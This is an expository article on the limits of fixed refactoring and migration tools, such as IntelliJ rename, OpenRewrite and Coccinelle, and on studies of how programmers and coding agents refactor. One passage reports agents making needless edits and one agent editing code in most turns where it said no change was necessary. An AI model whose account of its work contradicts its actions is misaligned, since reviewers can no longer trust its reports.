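# Code and data changes that fixed transformation tools cannot make

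## Fixed transformation tools and the changes outside them

Much of the work on existing software adds nothing that a user would notice. Programmers rename things, split long functions, replace one library with another, or move records into a new database layout. Refactoring is restructuring a program without changing its behaviour, and migration is moving code or data to another library, language version, kind of processor or storage format. The work is repetitive, and since the 1990s programmers have had tools that do parts of it. A fixed transformation tool is a program that changes code or data only through a predefined set of operations, such as "rename method" or "add column", and gives the same output for the same input.

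A programmer might, for example, use her editor's rename operation to change the name of a class in a Java billing program from `InvoicePrinter` to `InvoiceRenderer`. The tool rewrites the class's declaration and every reference to it in the code, making 200 edits in 60 files. The program compiles but crashes at start-up, because a settings file still contains the line `printer=com.shop.InvoicePrinter`, which the program uses to find the class by name at run time. The tool missed that line because it searched for references in the code, and the settings line is only text.

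JetBrains' help page *Rename refactorings* lists separate options in its Java editor, IntelliJ IDEA, for renaming in comments and strings and in other text occurrences. For Java classes, the comments-and-strings option was off by default in version 2020.3.1, according to a reply in the support thread *Any way to disable or set default refactor preview behaviour?*. Turning on every option can replace missed changes with unwanted ones. JetBrains (2024) warns users of its editor WebStorm about "dynamic" usages, where the tool cannot establish what a name refers to. In the company's example, renaming the field `target` in one interface also changes `e.target` in an unrelated click handler. *How Do I Refactor This?* (2021), a study of questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, covers requests to rename database elements and the contents of XML files.

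An invariant is a property that a change must preserve, such as the program's behaviour in the invoice example or the number of records in a data move. A precondition is a condition that must hold for an operation to be safe, for instance that no other class is already named `InvoiceRenderer`. Coverage is the share of required changes that the tool completes, and the figure means little without the unit counted (edits, commits, lines, files or projects). The remainder is the required change left after the tool has done all it can, which is one line in the invoice example. The programmer makes this change with a free-form edit, which a person or an AI agent writes directly into the text of a file, with no guarantee from a tool.

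### What a precondition guarantees

The idea of an operation with preconditions goes back to Opdyke's doctoral thesis, *Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks* (1992), which defined a set of restructuring operations that preserve a program's behaviour as long as their preconditions hold. For most of the operations, it was almost trivial to show that they preserve behaviour. A few have preconditions that are undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program. A tool that must preserve behaviour therefore has to use a conservative test for these preconditions, which will sometimes reject a safe change.

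Even renaming a method has a long precondition. *Refactoring Composite to Visitor and Inverse Transformation in Java* (2011) gives one version for renaming method *m* to *n* in class *c*. The tool must know all of *c*'s subclasses and find *m* in *c* with the expected parameter types. Neither *c* nor any subclass may already define a method named *n*, *c* may not inherit one, and *m* may not be overloaded. Most of these conditions guard against name collisions. *Language-Parametric Reference Synthesis (Extended)* (2025) gives a small Java example of a collision between fields, in which renaming `x` to `y` makes an existing reference to a different `y` resolve to the renamed field.

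Many tools check and edit a program's syntax tree, the structured form that a parser produces, instead of its text. OpenRewrite, an open-source tool used mainly for Java, works on a tree that also includes type information. Its operations, called recipes, are a kind of codemod, a script that automatically makes one kind of code change across many files. OpenRewrite's *Recipe conventions and best practices* requires a recipe to always produce the same result from the same tree and configuration, and to change nothing if it cannot determine that a change is safe.

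These two properties are the reason to route an AI system's "refactor" or "migrate" step through such a tool. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task done. If it rewrites 60 files freely, a reviewer must read all 60, and a second run may produce different edits. If it asks the tool to rename `InvoicePrinter`, the reviewer can judge a one-line request, knows what kind of edit followed, and can repeat the run on a clean copy to confirm that there were no other changes. Yasuhara and Hayashi (2026) argue for the same division of labour in *Formalizing and Automating Fine-Grained Move Refactorings Across Methods*, with a model or a developer deciding where code belongs and a deterministic engine checking the conditions and making the move. They expect this division to matter more as agents chain many small edits, because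 a check at each step keeps errors from compounding.

A fixed tool's effect can be known in advance and still be wrong. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) collects 226 reported bugs in the refactoring operations of three widely used Java editors. In 185 of them the resulting program no longer compiled, and in 41 it compiled but behaved differently. In one bug, IntelliJ IDEA's operation for turning a stretch of code into a new method moved an array access out from behind the `if` that protected it, so a program that used to print "ok" stopped with an error. Bug reports can't establish how often these operations fail, but they do show that a tool's guarantee is only as good as the preconditions its developers thought to write. However, a fixed tool's errors recur identically, so one repair to the tool removes them everywhere.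 A machine-checked proof gives a stronger guarantee and exists for at least one operation, renaming global variables in C, but *Renaming Global Variables in C Mechanically Proved Correct* (2016) leaves inline assembly and separately compiled files to future work.

### Three ways of falling outside

Fixed tools have no operation for some changes. Editors can move a whole method to another class, but they generally cannot move a single statement from one method into another. There is demand for such moves. Yasuhara and Hayashi cite an average of 31.56 instances per project of one kind, which turns a parameter into a local variable inside the called method. Tool makers face the same limitation when upgrading their own tools. OpenRewrite has a recipe that migrates users' recipes from version 7 to version 8, but some of them need converting into "scanning recipes", which gather information from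 many files before editing any. OpenRewrite's *Rewrite 7 to 8 migration* (2023) describes that conversion as too substantial to automate and leaves it to the user.

In other cases the tool has the operation, but a precondition is not met or the analysis fails. An OpenRewrite recipe that cleans up local variable names does not rename class fields, because code outside the project might be using them. For recipes that run but change nothing, OpenRewrite's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* first lists missing type information, for example from a badly configured dependency, and then files that the parser could not read.

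Fixed tools refuse some changes that would be safe. Yasuhara and Hayashi built the missing statement moves as an add-on for IntelliJ IDEA, which pushes a statement into a called method only if exactly one place in the program calls that method. In ten Java projects, 9,077 of 67,509 methods (13.4%) qualify as targets. They acknowledge that the rule rejects some harmless moves, such as those where identical statements precede every call. According to *Diagnosing Refactoring Dangers* (2024), overly strong preconditions prevent correct changes and overly weak ones allow incorrect changes.

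Loosening them can let through moves that change what the code does, as the same add-on illustrates. Yasuhara and Hayashi chose not to enforce the order of side effects (things a statement does beyond computing a value, such as printing or adding to a list) and left that to the developer's judgement. Between 93.3% and 97.0% of the moves compiled, depending on the kind of move, but code that compiles can still fail its tests. On the one project where they ran the tests for their case study, the pass rate ranged from 26.8% to 88.5%. They applied every move that the conditions allowed, sensible or not, so these rates do not predict how a developer's chosen moves would fare.

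The `InvoicePrinter` rename failed differently. Its precondition held and all 200 of its edits were correct, but it left necessary work undone. This is the most awkward of the three cases to supervise, because the tool reports success and the supervisor has no reason to look for what is missing.

A change that the tool could have made but was not used for belongs in none of these groups. Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code gained a rename tool for AI agents in early 2026. Its release notes, *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026), report that agents strongly prefer `grep`, a plain text search, although it is worse for the purpose. An agent that renames by text search makes a free-form edit, but this is not evidence of a limit in the rename tool, so counting such edits as remainder would overstate how much work needs free-form editing.

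Whether a fixed tool can make a change sometimes depends on whether someone picks the targets for it. *Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Apache Flink, an open-source data-processing system, in which a developer replaced the concept "join hint" with "query hint". The change involved 24 program elements and 280 places in the code, across 39 files. An editor's rename operation handles one identifier at a time, so it could complete the change in 24 runs if someone picked the targets, but it has no way to identify which names belong together. Text matching would not identify them either, because the developer deliberately kept the names of public methods such as `getAllJoinHints`.

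### Coverage depends on the unit

The tool made 200 of the 201 edits needed for the invoice rename, so its coverage was 99.5% by edits. Its coverage was 98.4% by files, or 60 of 61. Its coverage by projects was zero because the program does not start. Coverage by edits is a fair guide to the typing saved, while a manager can use coverage by projects to see how many projects somebody still has to open.

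The same effect appears in measurements of agents. Bellur and colleagues gave the Flink task to the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The agent renamed 6 of the 24 elements and reached 4 of the 39 files, so its score is 25% by elements and 10% by files.

Small gaps in a tool's coverage add up quickly over a whole project. Suppose a migration takes *n* steps and the tool covers each one with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The chance that it covers them all is *p*ⁿ. With 95% coverage per step and 20 steps, that chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Nearly two in three projects would then have at least one step the tool can't cover, even though the average project has only one. For the tool to finish 90% of such projects unaided, *p* would have to be about 99.5%.

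*MigrateLib* (Islam, Jha and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for GPT-4o, a language model rather than a fixed tool, which was used to replace one Python library with another in 314 real migrations. GPT-4o made 94% of the individual code changes correctly, but completed only 57% of the migrations correctly. There were 2,910 changes in all, about 9.3 per migration. If each change independently had a 94% chance of being correct, a migration of that size would be fully correct roughly 56% of the time (0.94 to the power 9.3). The match is this close partly by luck, because migrations differ in size and the 94% doesn't cover every change. *An Empirical Study of Python Library Migration Using Large Language Models* (2025), the earlier version of the study, makes clear that the figure leaves out all changes in any migration where the model gave no usable response or produced a syntax error.

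Treating steps as independent is a simplification, because steps in one project share causes of failure. OpenRewrite's upgrade to Java 17 consists of 180 recipes. According to OpenRewrite, if one recipe inserts code with missing type information, later recipes can neither match nor modify that code, so a single fault can make several steps fail. For a given per-step success rate, such clustering raises the share of projects that are completed. With twenty steps per project and a 95% success rate per step, 95% of projects would be completed if all the steps in a project always succeeded or failed together, but none would be if every project had exactly one failed step. Calculating the per-project success rate from the per-step rate therefore requires knowing how the failures are grouped.

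### Fallbacks and the flexibility cost

A fallback is a team's policy for handling the remainder. The team can leave the old code in place and mark it so that the gap stays visible, give the change to a person, or let a coding agent make the edit in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the project where mistakes do no harm until someone accepts the result. It can also write a tool extension, a new operation or rule that covers part of the remainder. Yasuhara and Hayashi did this for statement moves, and added twenty more preconditions and steps after trying their first version on a real project. Which option takes the least effort depends a good deal on how often the same change will recur.

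Designers of AI systems must choose what the AI falls back on when a fixed tool cannot make a change. In a tool-only design, the AI may choose and order the tool's operations but may not make free-form edits. A hybrid design applies fixed operations first and uses free-form edits for the remainder. The loss of flexibility in a tool-only design is the work it leaves undone, or does using more resources, compared with a design that allows free-form edits.

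In the billing program, the only change the fixed tools cannot make is to one line in a settings file, and an operation for changing configuration values would cover it. An operation that replaces any text in any file would cover every change, but it would be free-form editing. Agents that connect to IntelliJ IDEA already have such an operation. JetBrains' *MCP Server*, which describes the interface outside programs use to control the editor, lists a command that applies an arbitrary patch alongside a rename that updates all references.

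## Everyday refactoring by programmers and by coding agents

Programmers do most of their refactoring by hand, even when their editor has an operation for the job. *How We Refactor, and How We Know It* (Murphy-Hill, Parnin and Black, 2009) put the manual share at almost 90%. The editor had an operation for more than 80% of the refactorings in the study, so the manual share does not show how much everyday refactoring fixed tools can express.

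### What the 90% figure counts

Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared logs of refactoring tool use with the version history of the same work. The logs came from Eclipse, a widely used Java editor, and recorded the refactoring operations that four developers ran between December 2005 and August 2007. Two of the researchers compared by eye the code before and after each of 40 commits, which are batches of changes saved together. They listed the refactorings they saw and checked whether a logged tool run could account for each one. The four developers worked mainly on Eclipse's own refactoring tools, so they almost certainly knew about them.

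Eclipse's own developers made 175 refactorings in the 40 commits. Eclipse had an operation for 145 of these, but about 129 of the 145 (89%) had no matching tool run and were counted as manual. Adding the 30 for which Eclipse had no operation brings the manual total to about 159 of the 175 refactorings (91%), though only those 30 (17% of the 175) were ones Eclipse could not do.

The manual share is uncertain because some logs may be missing, for instance if a developer worked on a second computer. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted only commits to code that had at least one logged tool run since the previous commit, the share fell from 89% to 73%. The sample of forty commits is also small. Black (2012), in the journal version of *How We Refactor, and How We Know It*, reports on a larger group of four Eclipse developers and eight developers of Mylyn, an add-on for Eclipse. Tool use was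 11% among the Eclipse developers and 9% among the Mylyn developers, so the low rate was not limited to one team.

A second count gives a slightly higher figure for work the tool could not do. *How are Developers Using Refactoring Tools?* (Murphy-Hill, 2016) describes 80 commits from two small teams of Eclipse users. Of the 287 refactorings in those commits, 70 (24%) had no Eclipse operation. Most of the 70 removed dead code, such as an unused method or a needless type conversion. Others changed a method from `public` to `private`, swapped two statements, replaced an array with a list, or replaced a literal value with a named constant. Murphy-Hill concluded that the tools largely support the kinds of refactoring people do.

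It seems that a fixed tool could, in principle, make most of these unsupported changes. The most common one in the 2009 sample, with eight cases, was changing a property such as `static` or `final`. This is a one-word edit, and a compiler can check most of the conditions for making it safely. IntelliJ IDEA now has a "safe delete" operation for unused methods and parameters. Replacing an array with a list is harder, because every line that reads or writes the array has to change. The 17% and 24% therefore measure what was missing from one editor's menu at one time, and tool extensions could support some of the missing changes.

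Both counts also cover only refactorings, but programmers usually make small refactorings while doing other work, such as adding a feature. Murphy-Hill and colleagues call this "floss refactoring", and it accounted for 91% of refactorings in the two teams they studied. The 2009 study also drew on recordings of 41 volunteer programmers, who used a refactoring tool without any manual editing in at most 10 of 2,671 commits. Eclipse could have covered 83% of the refactorings in the 40 sampled commits, but refactoring tools alone could have produced very few whole commits. This is a serious limit for an AI system that must finish a whole programming task using only refactoring operations, but it hardly affects one that is asked to refactor as a separate step.

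### Studies that count from a fixed list

In *A Comparative Study of Manual and Automated Refactorings*, Negara, Chen and colleagues (2013) recorded every edit so that they did not have to guess what happened between saved versions of the code. Ten professional programmers and 13 students and interns installed a recorder in Eclipse and worked as usual for a total of 1,520 hours. An algorithm then inferred refactorings from the changes to the syntax tree. For example, if a programmer deleted a variable's declaration and replaced each use of the variable with its initial value, the algorithm recorded an "inline local variable" refactoring. It found 5,371 refactorings, of which programmers made 2,820 (53%) by hand and 2,551 with a tool.

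The algorithm could recognise ten kinds of refactoring, which Negara and colleagues chose because earlier work had found them to be the most popular *automated* refactorings. All 2,820 manual refactorings were therefore of kinds that Eclipse could perform, and the algorithm did not count changes of any other kind. The study is good evidence that programmers leave refactoring tools unused, but it does not measure how much refactoring the tools cannot do.

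The choice of refactoring kinds probably also lowered the manual share, because it excluded kinds that people seldom automate. Negara and colleagues also left out refactorings that touched only one line, which people may be especially likely to do by hand. These choices may explain some of the difference between 53% and 90%, although the participants and methods differed too.

The recordings exposed a bias in studies based on commits. Later edits overwrote 30% of the refactorings before they reached the version history, as when a programmer renamed a field twice and committed only the second name. This happened to 40% of the manual refactorings but only 16% of the automated ones, so studies based on commits are likely to miss a larger share of the manual refactorings.

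### Why programmers leave the tool alone

A programmer who refactors by hand may have left a suitable operation unused, may have distrusted it, or may have had no such operation to use. *One Thousand and One Stories* (Golubev, Kurbatova and colleagues, 2021), the largest survey on the subject, has data on the first two cases. JetBrains sent the survey to paying customers and received 1,183 complete responses, a response rate of 6%. Of the respondents who had recently renamed, extracted or moved code by hand, 1,014 chose one or more reasons for not using the editor's operation.

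| Reason | Share of respondents | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Not sure the operation would work as wanted | 48.4% | Distrusted |
| Easier to do by hand | 45.6% | Unused |
| Did not think of using it | 24.7% | Unused |
| Did not know about it | 21.7% | Unused |
| Earlier bad experience | 15.9% | Distrusted |

The question presupposed that the editor had a suitable operation, so "unsupported" could hardly be one of the main answers. Some respondents came closest to it in their free-text replies, where they mentioned trouble with refactorings that significantly change the program's logic.

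Tool use varied greatly with the kind of change. In the previous month, 85.8% of respondents had used the editor's rename operation and 54.7% its extract operation, which turns a piece of code into a new method or variable. Its move operation had been used by 38.6%, while 57.5% had moved code by copying and pasting it. These figures are compatible with the 11% and 9% from the commit studies, which measure the share of refactorings done with tools rather than the share of people who used an operation at least once in a month.

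Programmers often have good reason to think refactoring is easier by hand. In recordings by Negara and colleagues, every kind of manual refactoring except extracting a method took less than about 25 seconds on average. Habit also plays a part. Murphy-Hill quotes a programmer who would start copying and pasting without thinking, realise a few seconds later that a tool would have been easier, and finish by hand anyway. Vakilian, Chen and colleagues (2012) studied about 1,268 hours of recorded programming and found that programmers prefer lightweight ways of starting a refactoring tool and usually make small changes with it.

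*A study of refactorings during software change tasks* (Eilertsen and Murphy, 2021) shows at which steps programmers stop short of using a refactoring tool. The researchers watched 17 developers attempt three tasks in IntelliJ IDEA on a cut-down copy of a Java utility library. The tasks were to move 12 test methods to a new class, remove two redundant methods, and remove a parameter from eight pairs of methods. The instructions did not mention refactoring, but each task suited at least one of the editor's refactoring operations.

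Developers showed awareness of a useful tool operation in 32 of the 51 attempts, tried one in 23, and kept the result in 17. Of the other 34 attempts, they showed no awareness of one in 19, were aware of one but didn't try it in nine, and tried one but gave up on it in six. Eilertsen and Murphy also ran a detection program on the finished code. It found 385 refactorings, across every developer and every task, so they all had real opportunities to use the tool, whether or not they took them.

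Some developers thought of the tool only after they had made the change. One doubted that he would learn as much about the code from using "safe delete" as from changing it step by step. Another abandoned an operation when he found that it would update the tests along with the program, because he wanted to check his new code against the old tests. Two developers selected the methods they wanted to move, but the editor ignored the selection and offered to move the whole class.

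Other attempts violated a tool's precondition. In the second task, four developers tried to inline a method, which replaces each call to it with its contents. The method's structure caused an error, all four misread the message, and three finished the change by hand. In the third task, removing the parameter could leave two methods with the same signature, which the editor flagged as a conflict. Most developers who tried a tool there let it make part of the change and did the rest themselves, much as a hybrid system splits the work. These cases fall between changes for which developers distrusted the tool and changes the tool did not support, and a study that records only "tool" or "manual" cannot separate them.

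Eilertsen and Murphy chose tasks that suited the tools, so their results cannot show how often a tool has no operation for a refactoring. Only two of the human studies here, both based on reading commits by eye, give this figure, at 17% and 24% of refactorings in Eclipse.

The three groups have different consequences for an AI system. Programmers sometimes forget that an operation exists or decide that typing would be quicker, but a system confined to a fixed tool has to use it, so it would make most of the supported changes that programmers now make by hand. Distrust of the tools deserves more weight, since the bug reports that Gheyi and colleagues collected show that editors sometimes break code. The unsupported changes are the only ones that a tool-only system certainly could not make.

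### What detection programs recognise

Eclipse's logs recorded which operations people ran. Studies of coding agents usually have no such log, so they rely on detection programs, which compare two versions of the code and list the refactorings that could turn one into the other. The most widely used for Java are RefactoringMiner and RefDiff.

Oliveira, Gheyi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a better understanding of the mechanics of refactoring detection tools*, tested how well the output of such tools matches what programmers see. They made six small changes to Java programs of at most 18 lines, each with a single Eclipse operation, and asked 53 developers of popular Java projects which refactorings they saw. In four of the six cases, most developers named the operation Eclipse had run. The detection tools often reported something else. For example, after an "inline method", RefactoringMiner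 reported a renamed variable because Eclipse had introduced a new variable next to the old one.

The programs also over-count. When Eclipse moved one method from a class down into its subclasses, the programs reported a separate refactoring for each subclass. When Eclipse renamed a class, they also reported changed parameter types, variable types and return types, because each mention of the class had a new name. More than 75% of the developers saw only one rename. The number of detected refactorings can therefore be several times the number of operations a person or agent would need, and it omits any change outside the detector's list.

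### Refactoring in agents' commits

*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) used RefactoringMiner to find refactorings in Java code that coding agents such as OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Cursor had contributed to open-source projects. The tool found 51,412 refactorings in 14,998 commits. Refactoring was an explicit aim of 3,907 of these commits (26.1%), which contained 32,611 of the refactorings. The other 18,801, more than a third, were in commits with no such stated aim, so agents also refactor while doing other things.

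Within the explicit refactoring commits, the most frequent operations were renaming a variable (7.6%) and changing a variable's type (6.8%). Changes inside methods made up 27.6% of the agents' refactorings, compared with 24.4% for human programmers. About half of the agents' refactorings (52.4%) were high-level, which include changes to the signatures of classes, methods and fields. By these measures, agents do much the same everyday refactoring as people.

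RefactoringMiner recognises 103 types of refactoring, and all 51,412 refactorings in the study belong to one of them. The study can therefore compare the types, but it cannot show what share of the agents' edits fit none of them. A type on RefactoringMiner's list may also have no matching operation in an editor, since Eilertsen and Murphy put the number of refactoring operations in mainstream Java and C# editors at over 40. Some of the changes to variable types could also be side effects of renaming classes, as in the test by Oliveira and colleagues.

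*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026), another study of agents, does report changes that have no name. The agents started with 60 Java codebases that were already clean: 50 short textbook algorithms and ten highly graded student programs. A simulated user then asked for further refactoring ten times, without saying what to change or why. The agents were Codex, running GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini or GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.8. In 3,000 turns, they left the code unchanged only 454 times.

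Jiang and colleagues classified the changes with RefDiff. Named operations such as rename, move, extract and inline made up 7.2% to 20.6% of the outcomes, depending on the model. The other categories do not support the conclusion that the rest of an agent's refactoring needs free-form edits.

The largest category, "SAME (edited)", accounted for 27.5% of outcomes for Opus 4.8 on the algorithms and up to 52.4% for Sonnet 4.6. It contains classes and methods that RefDiff matched to their earlier versions but whose text had changed in a way that fit none of its named operations. RefDiff tracks classes, interfaces, enums (fixed lists of named values) and methods, but not local variables or single statements. If an agent renames a local variable, a change that Java editors have automated for decades, RefDiff records an edited method. Jiang and colleagues say that cosmetic rewrites such as renamings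 and reorderings dominate the edits outside the named operations. Fixed tools could therefore make an unknown but possibly large part of the changes in this category.

Most of the remaining outcomes were classes or methods with no counterpart in the earlier version. On the algorithms, Opus 4.8 added an average of 42.1 such elements per codebase and deleted 6.6. New code is a better candidate for work that a refactoring tool cannot do, but little of it was needed here. Most of the improvement in standard measures of code quality came in the first turn, and the agents then kept adding code for little gain. GPT-5.4 later removed an average of 13 of its own additions per algorithm. On the student programs, Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it said no change was necessary.

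Coverage counts only *required* changes, and this experiment had very few, so a tool-only system that skipped the unnamed edits would have lost almost nothing. It could still have done needless work, because the named operations were often needless too. On the student programs, GPT-5.4 extracted new methods or classes 27.5 times per codebase and folded code back together 0.5 times. An agent limited to a menu of operations could have produced the same growth.

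Choosing the right refactoring is a separate difficulty, as in the human decision to replace one concept with another in Apache Flink. *CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks built from large refactorings that people had made in open-source projects. Agents were scored by running each project's tests and checking whether new code patterns had replaced the old ones. The best agent scored 69.6% when given a detailed description of the refactoring, but no agent reached 8% when working directly from a prompt that named the area to improve in only a few words. The second score is harsh, because a sensible refactoring that differs from the human one earns little credit. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the difficulty lies in deciding what to change, and free-form editing does not remove that difficulty.

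### Six renames without a rename operation

Renaming is the refactoring that programmers most often leave to a tool. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) reports a result in which plain text search beat code analysis at renaming. The study compared agents that used `grep` to agents that navigated code with a language server. A language server is a program that analyses a codebase and answers questions from an editor or agent, such as where the code uses a given function.

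In the rename test, the agent had to change a function's name everywhere it was used. The test covered six helper functions from `requests`, a small Python library, each used in two to six files. One version of the agent had text search, a second had the language server's list of locations, and a third had the same list with the surrounding lines of code. All three versions could read files and made the edits themselves. The study as a whole used Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and one of the two files of rename results is labelled "opus".

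| How the agent found the places to change | Renames completed | Files fully converted |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | 100% | 100% |
| Server's list of locations | 67% | 93.0% |
| Server's list with surrounding code | 83% | 95.8% |

These percentages are weak evidence because they come from only six tasks, each run two or three times. The 83% corresponds to five renames out of six. The paper's abstract says that the agent with bare locations failed three-quarters of the renames, which does not match the one-third in the results.

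Neither version with the language server had a rename operation. The server listed the places where the code referred to the function, and the agent edited each one freely. A rename operation computes all the edits itself, so an agent cannot overlook a location that the server has found. The experiment compares two ways of searching before free-form editing, so it gives no direct evidence of how a fixed rename tool would have performed.

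Both versions with the server failed to rename `default_hooks` completely because they missed the same comment, which mentioned the function by name. The server had returned all six real references, which do not include comments. Many rename operations would also leave that comment unchanged by default. In the Eclipse versions that Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied, the option to update comments and strings when renaming a class was off by default, and the developers of the refactoring tools switched it on 15% of the time. Another option, on by default, updated full class names in text files other than Java code. An option like that could have updated the line in the settings file that broke the invented billing program, so a single option can determine whether a tool makes this kind of change.

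How much the comment matters depends on the goal. Xu counted a rename as complete only if the library still loaded and a text search found no trace of the old name. A stale comment can mislead the next reader, but it doesn't change how the program runs. The test also favoured text search to some extent, because it used a text search to check for leftovers. The agent that saw the surrounding code failed only on `default_hooks`, so it would apparently have completed all six renames if the goal had been a working program.

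The server could also return incomplete results for real code. For one function, the first server Xu tried returned 5 of 15 references, and a better one returned 14. Even the second returned only one result until the test program had opened all the source files, which took about 15 seconds per run. Xu corrected both problems before measuring the results in the table. A rename operation using the same incomplete index would probably miss the same places and still report success, as the invoice rename did.

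Text search has the opposite weakness of matching unrelated text, although this did not show up with these six names. In a separate test, Xu asked agents to list every place that calls a given function. On `requests`, 76% of the places listed with text search were real calls, against 100% with the server, but with either method the agent found only about two-thirds of the real calls. In hono, a web framework written in TypeScript, only 7% of the places listed with text search for a function called `parseAccept` were real calls, because many comments, tests and similar names contained the same text. For a name like `parseAccept`, an agent that edits whatever a text search returns risks changing unrelated code, whereas a rename operation would at worst leave some comments out of date.

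## The Linux kernel: writing a new rule for each kind of change

An editor's refactoring menu offers every project the same few dozen operations, but Linux kernel developers often need an operation that no other project would use. When a function in one of the kernel's internal libraries changes, someone has to update every device driver (the code that runs one kind of hardware) that calls it. *Keeping Up with the Kernel* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts about 15,100 driver files in version 7.2, of which some 5,300 use the most widely shared library.

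Kernel developers can use Coccinelle, a tool first released in 2008, to write operations that fixed transformation tools lack. They describe a change in a short rule called a semantic patch, and Coccinelle applies it wherever it matches the kernel's C code. Each semantic patch extends the tool, and the kernel's history is the longest record of what happens when programmers add operations as they need them.

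### How a rule finds and rewrites code

Kernel code often allocates memory with `kmalloc` and then zeroes it with `memset`. In 2005 the kernel gained `kzalloc`, which does both. The following rule replaces the two older calls with `kzalloc`. It is adapted from a simplified example in *Documenting and Automating Collateral Evolutions in Linux Device Drivers* (Padioleau, Lawall and colleagues, 2008).

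```
@@
expression p, size, flags;
@@
- p = kmalloc(size, flags)
+ p = kzalloc(size, flags)
  ...
- memset(p, 0, size);
```

A minus sign marks code to remove and a plus sign marks code to add, as in the patches kernel developers already email each other. The names declared at the top are metavariables. Each can stand for any expression, but it must stand for the same one throughout a match. The rule therefore applies only if `memset` clears exactly the memory that `kmalloc` has just allocated.

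The three dots stand for any code in between. Coccinelle follows the paths that a running program could take through a function, not the order of lines in the file, so one minus line can delete several calls. In an example from *Semantic Patches* (Padioleau, Lawall and Muller, 2007), a single line removes two calls from a USB storage driver, one on the error path and one on the normal path. Coccinelle changes nothing unless the whole pattern fits. The rule's author can ignore spacing and comments, and can also ignore some differences in style because Coccinelle has a list of equivalent forms, such as `!p` and `p == NULL`.

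A semantic patch matches only complete names, while a text search can also match part of a longer name. The same tutorial describes an earlier update to calls of `end_request` in which somebody, probably using a search-and-replace script, also changed the unrelated function `swimiop_send_request`.

The `kzalloc` rule misses a driver for flash memory. That driver stores the new memory's address in `this->bbm`, copies the address to `bbm`, and clears the memory through `bbm`. Both names refer to the same memory, but `p` cannot stand for two different expressions, so the rule doesn't match. On request, Coccinelle lists such partial matches with the line numbers and the conflicting values. The developer can then edit the driver by hand or widen the rule with a second version:

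```
@@
expression p, q, size, flags;
@@
- p = kmalloc(size, flags)
+ p = kzalloc(size, flags)
  ...
  q = p;
  ...
- memset(q, 0, size);
```

This version covers drivers that copy the address once. A driver that copies it twice, or clears the memory in a separate function, would need another version. The full rule that Padioleau and colleagues wrote for this change was 309 lines long, and it completed the change in 90% of the 556 files that needed it.

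### Replaying 62 past changes

Padioleau and colleagues wrote semantic patches for 62 changes, including the `kzalloc` change, that kernel developers had already made, mostly by hand. They ran each semantic patch on the affected files as they were just before the change, then compared the result with the developers' version, ignoring whitespace and comments. Of the more than 5,800 driver files tested, Coccinelle completely updated over 93%. In more than 150 files, the developer had made a mistake and Coccinelle's version was correct.

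Coverage looks much lower when counted by change instead of by file. Of the 62 changes, 43 either affected very many places or had caused developers to make errors. In the published results for these 43, the rule completed every file for only 17. For the other 26, somebody would still have had to find and finish at least one driver. Results also varied widely between changes. A two-line rule that deleted an obsolete `#include` line completed 97% of 1,124 files, while a 493-line rule for a change to work queues, which hold tasks for later, completed 63% of 245.

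The 2007 tutorial contains a simplified version of the work-queue rule that relies on several assumptions about how a driver uses its queue. Only 45% of the 245 files met those assumptions, and the rule was correct for 91% of those, or about 41% of all the files. Widening the rule into the longer version raised coverage by roughly 22 percentage points, but Padioleau and colleagues still described it as incomplete because of the many special cases.

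Most of the failures came from code that Coccinelle could not trace. It did not follow a value from one variable to another, as in the flash memory driver, or a computation split among several functions. Macros, abbreviations that the compiler expands, caused similar trouble. Coccinelle also did not change text inside strings, so it could not remove a deleted value from a debugging message. This is the same kind of gap as the settings line in the invoice example, except that here a partial match often leads the developer to the file.

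Some of the misses are weak evidence of the tool's limits. The developer who renamed the type `termios` also added initialisation code to 23 files, but not to another 22 where the same conditions seemed to hold. Padioleau and colleagues could not find a reason for the difference, so they could not write a rule for it, and the 23 files counted as failures.

The 93% also leaves out changes for which nobody wrote a rule. Padioleau and colleagues found 35 very large changes and had time to study 23. When they tried to update one directory of Bluetooth drivers, their rules worked on every file, but they had no rules for four other changes. This was typically because they could not tell what the change required from the available information.

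### Ten years of use

By January 2018, kernel developers had made more than 6,000 commits with Coccinelle (Lawall and Muller, *Coccinelle*, 2018). The kernel's source code included 59 semantic patches that any developer could run. These figures measure adoption, not how many places the rules missed, because a commit history records only the edits that were made. Of 88 developers who had changed at least 100 files in a single commit since 2011, 39 (44%) had used Coccinelle at least once. The true share may be higher, because some developers do not mention the tool in their commit messages.

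Even when a tool makes the edits, developers still have to get them accepted into the kernel. In July 2007 Coccinelle's developers submitted a `kzalloc` patch that changed 166 calls in 146 files. Another developer welcomed the patch, but the kernel's rules required a separate submission for each part of the code, and at the time no script could determine who should receive each one. Large changes can still take years. Yang and colleagues describe how replacing one string-copying function, `strlcpy`, with another took from 2015 until version 6.8 and involved 159 commits by 49 developers.

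Coccinelle remains in regular use. *Advances in Semantic Patching for HPC-oriented Refactorings with Coccinelle* (2025) reports that developers also use it on other system software, such as systemd and Zephyr, and applies it to porting scientific programs from ordinary processors to graphics processors. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how kernel bugs are found and fixed, calls Coccinelle the most successful kernel repair technology in deployment by volume, but notes that the process is fully automatic only after a human has written the rule.

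### What a user-written rule guarantees

Coccinelle checks that a rule replaces a statement with a statement and an expression with an expression, but not that the program still behaves the same way. Lawall and Muller explain that this was deliberate, because developers also use rules to fix bugs, which means changing behaviour, and because proving that behaviour is unchanged would need slow, complicated analysis. A semantic patch therefore has only the preconditions its author writes into it.

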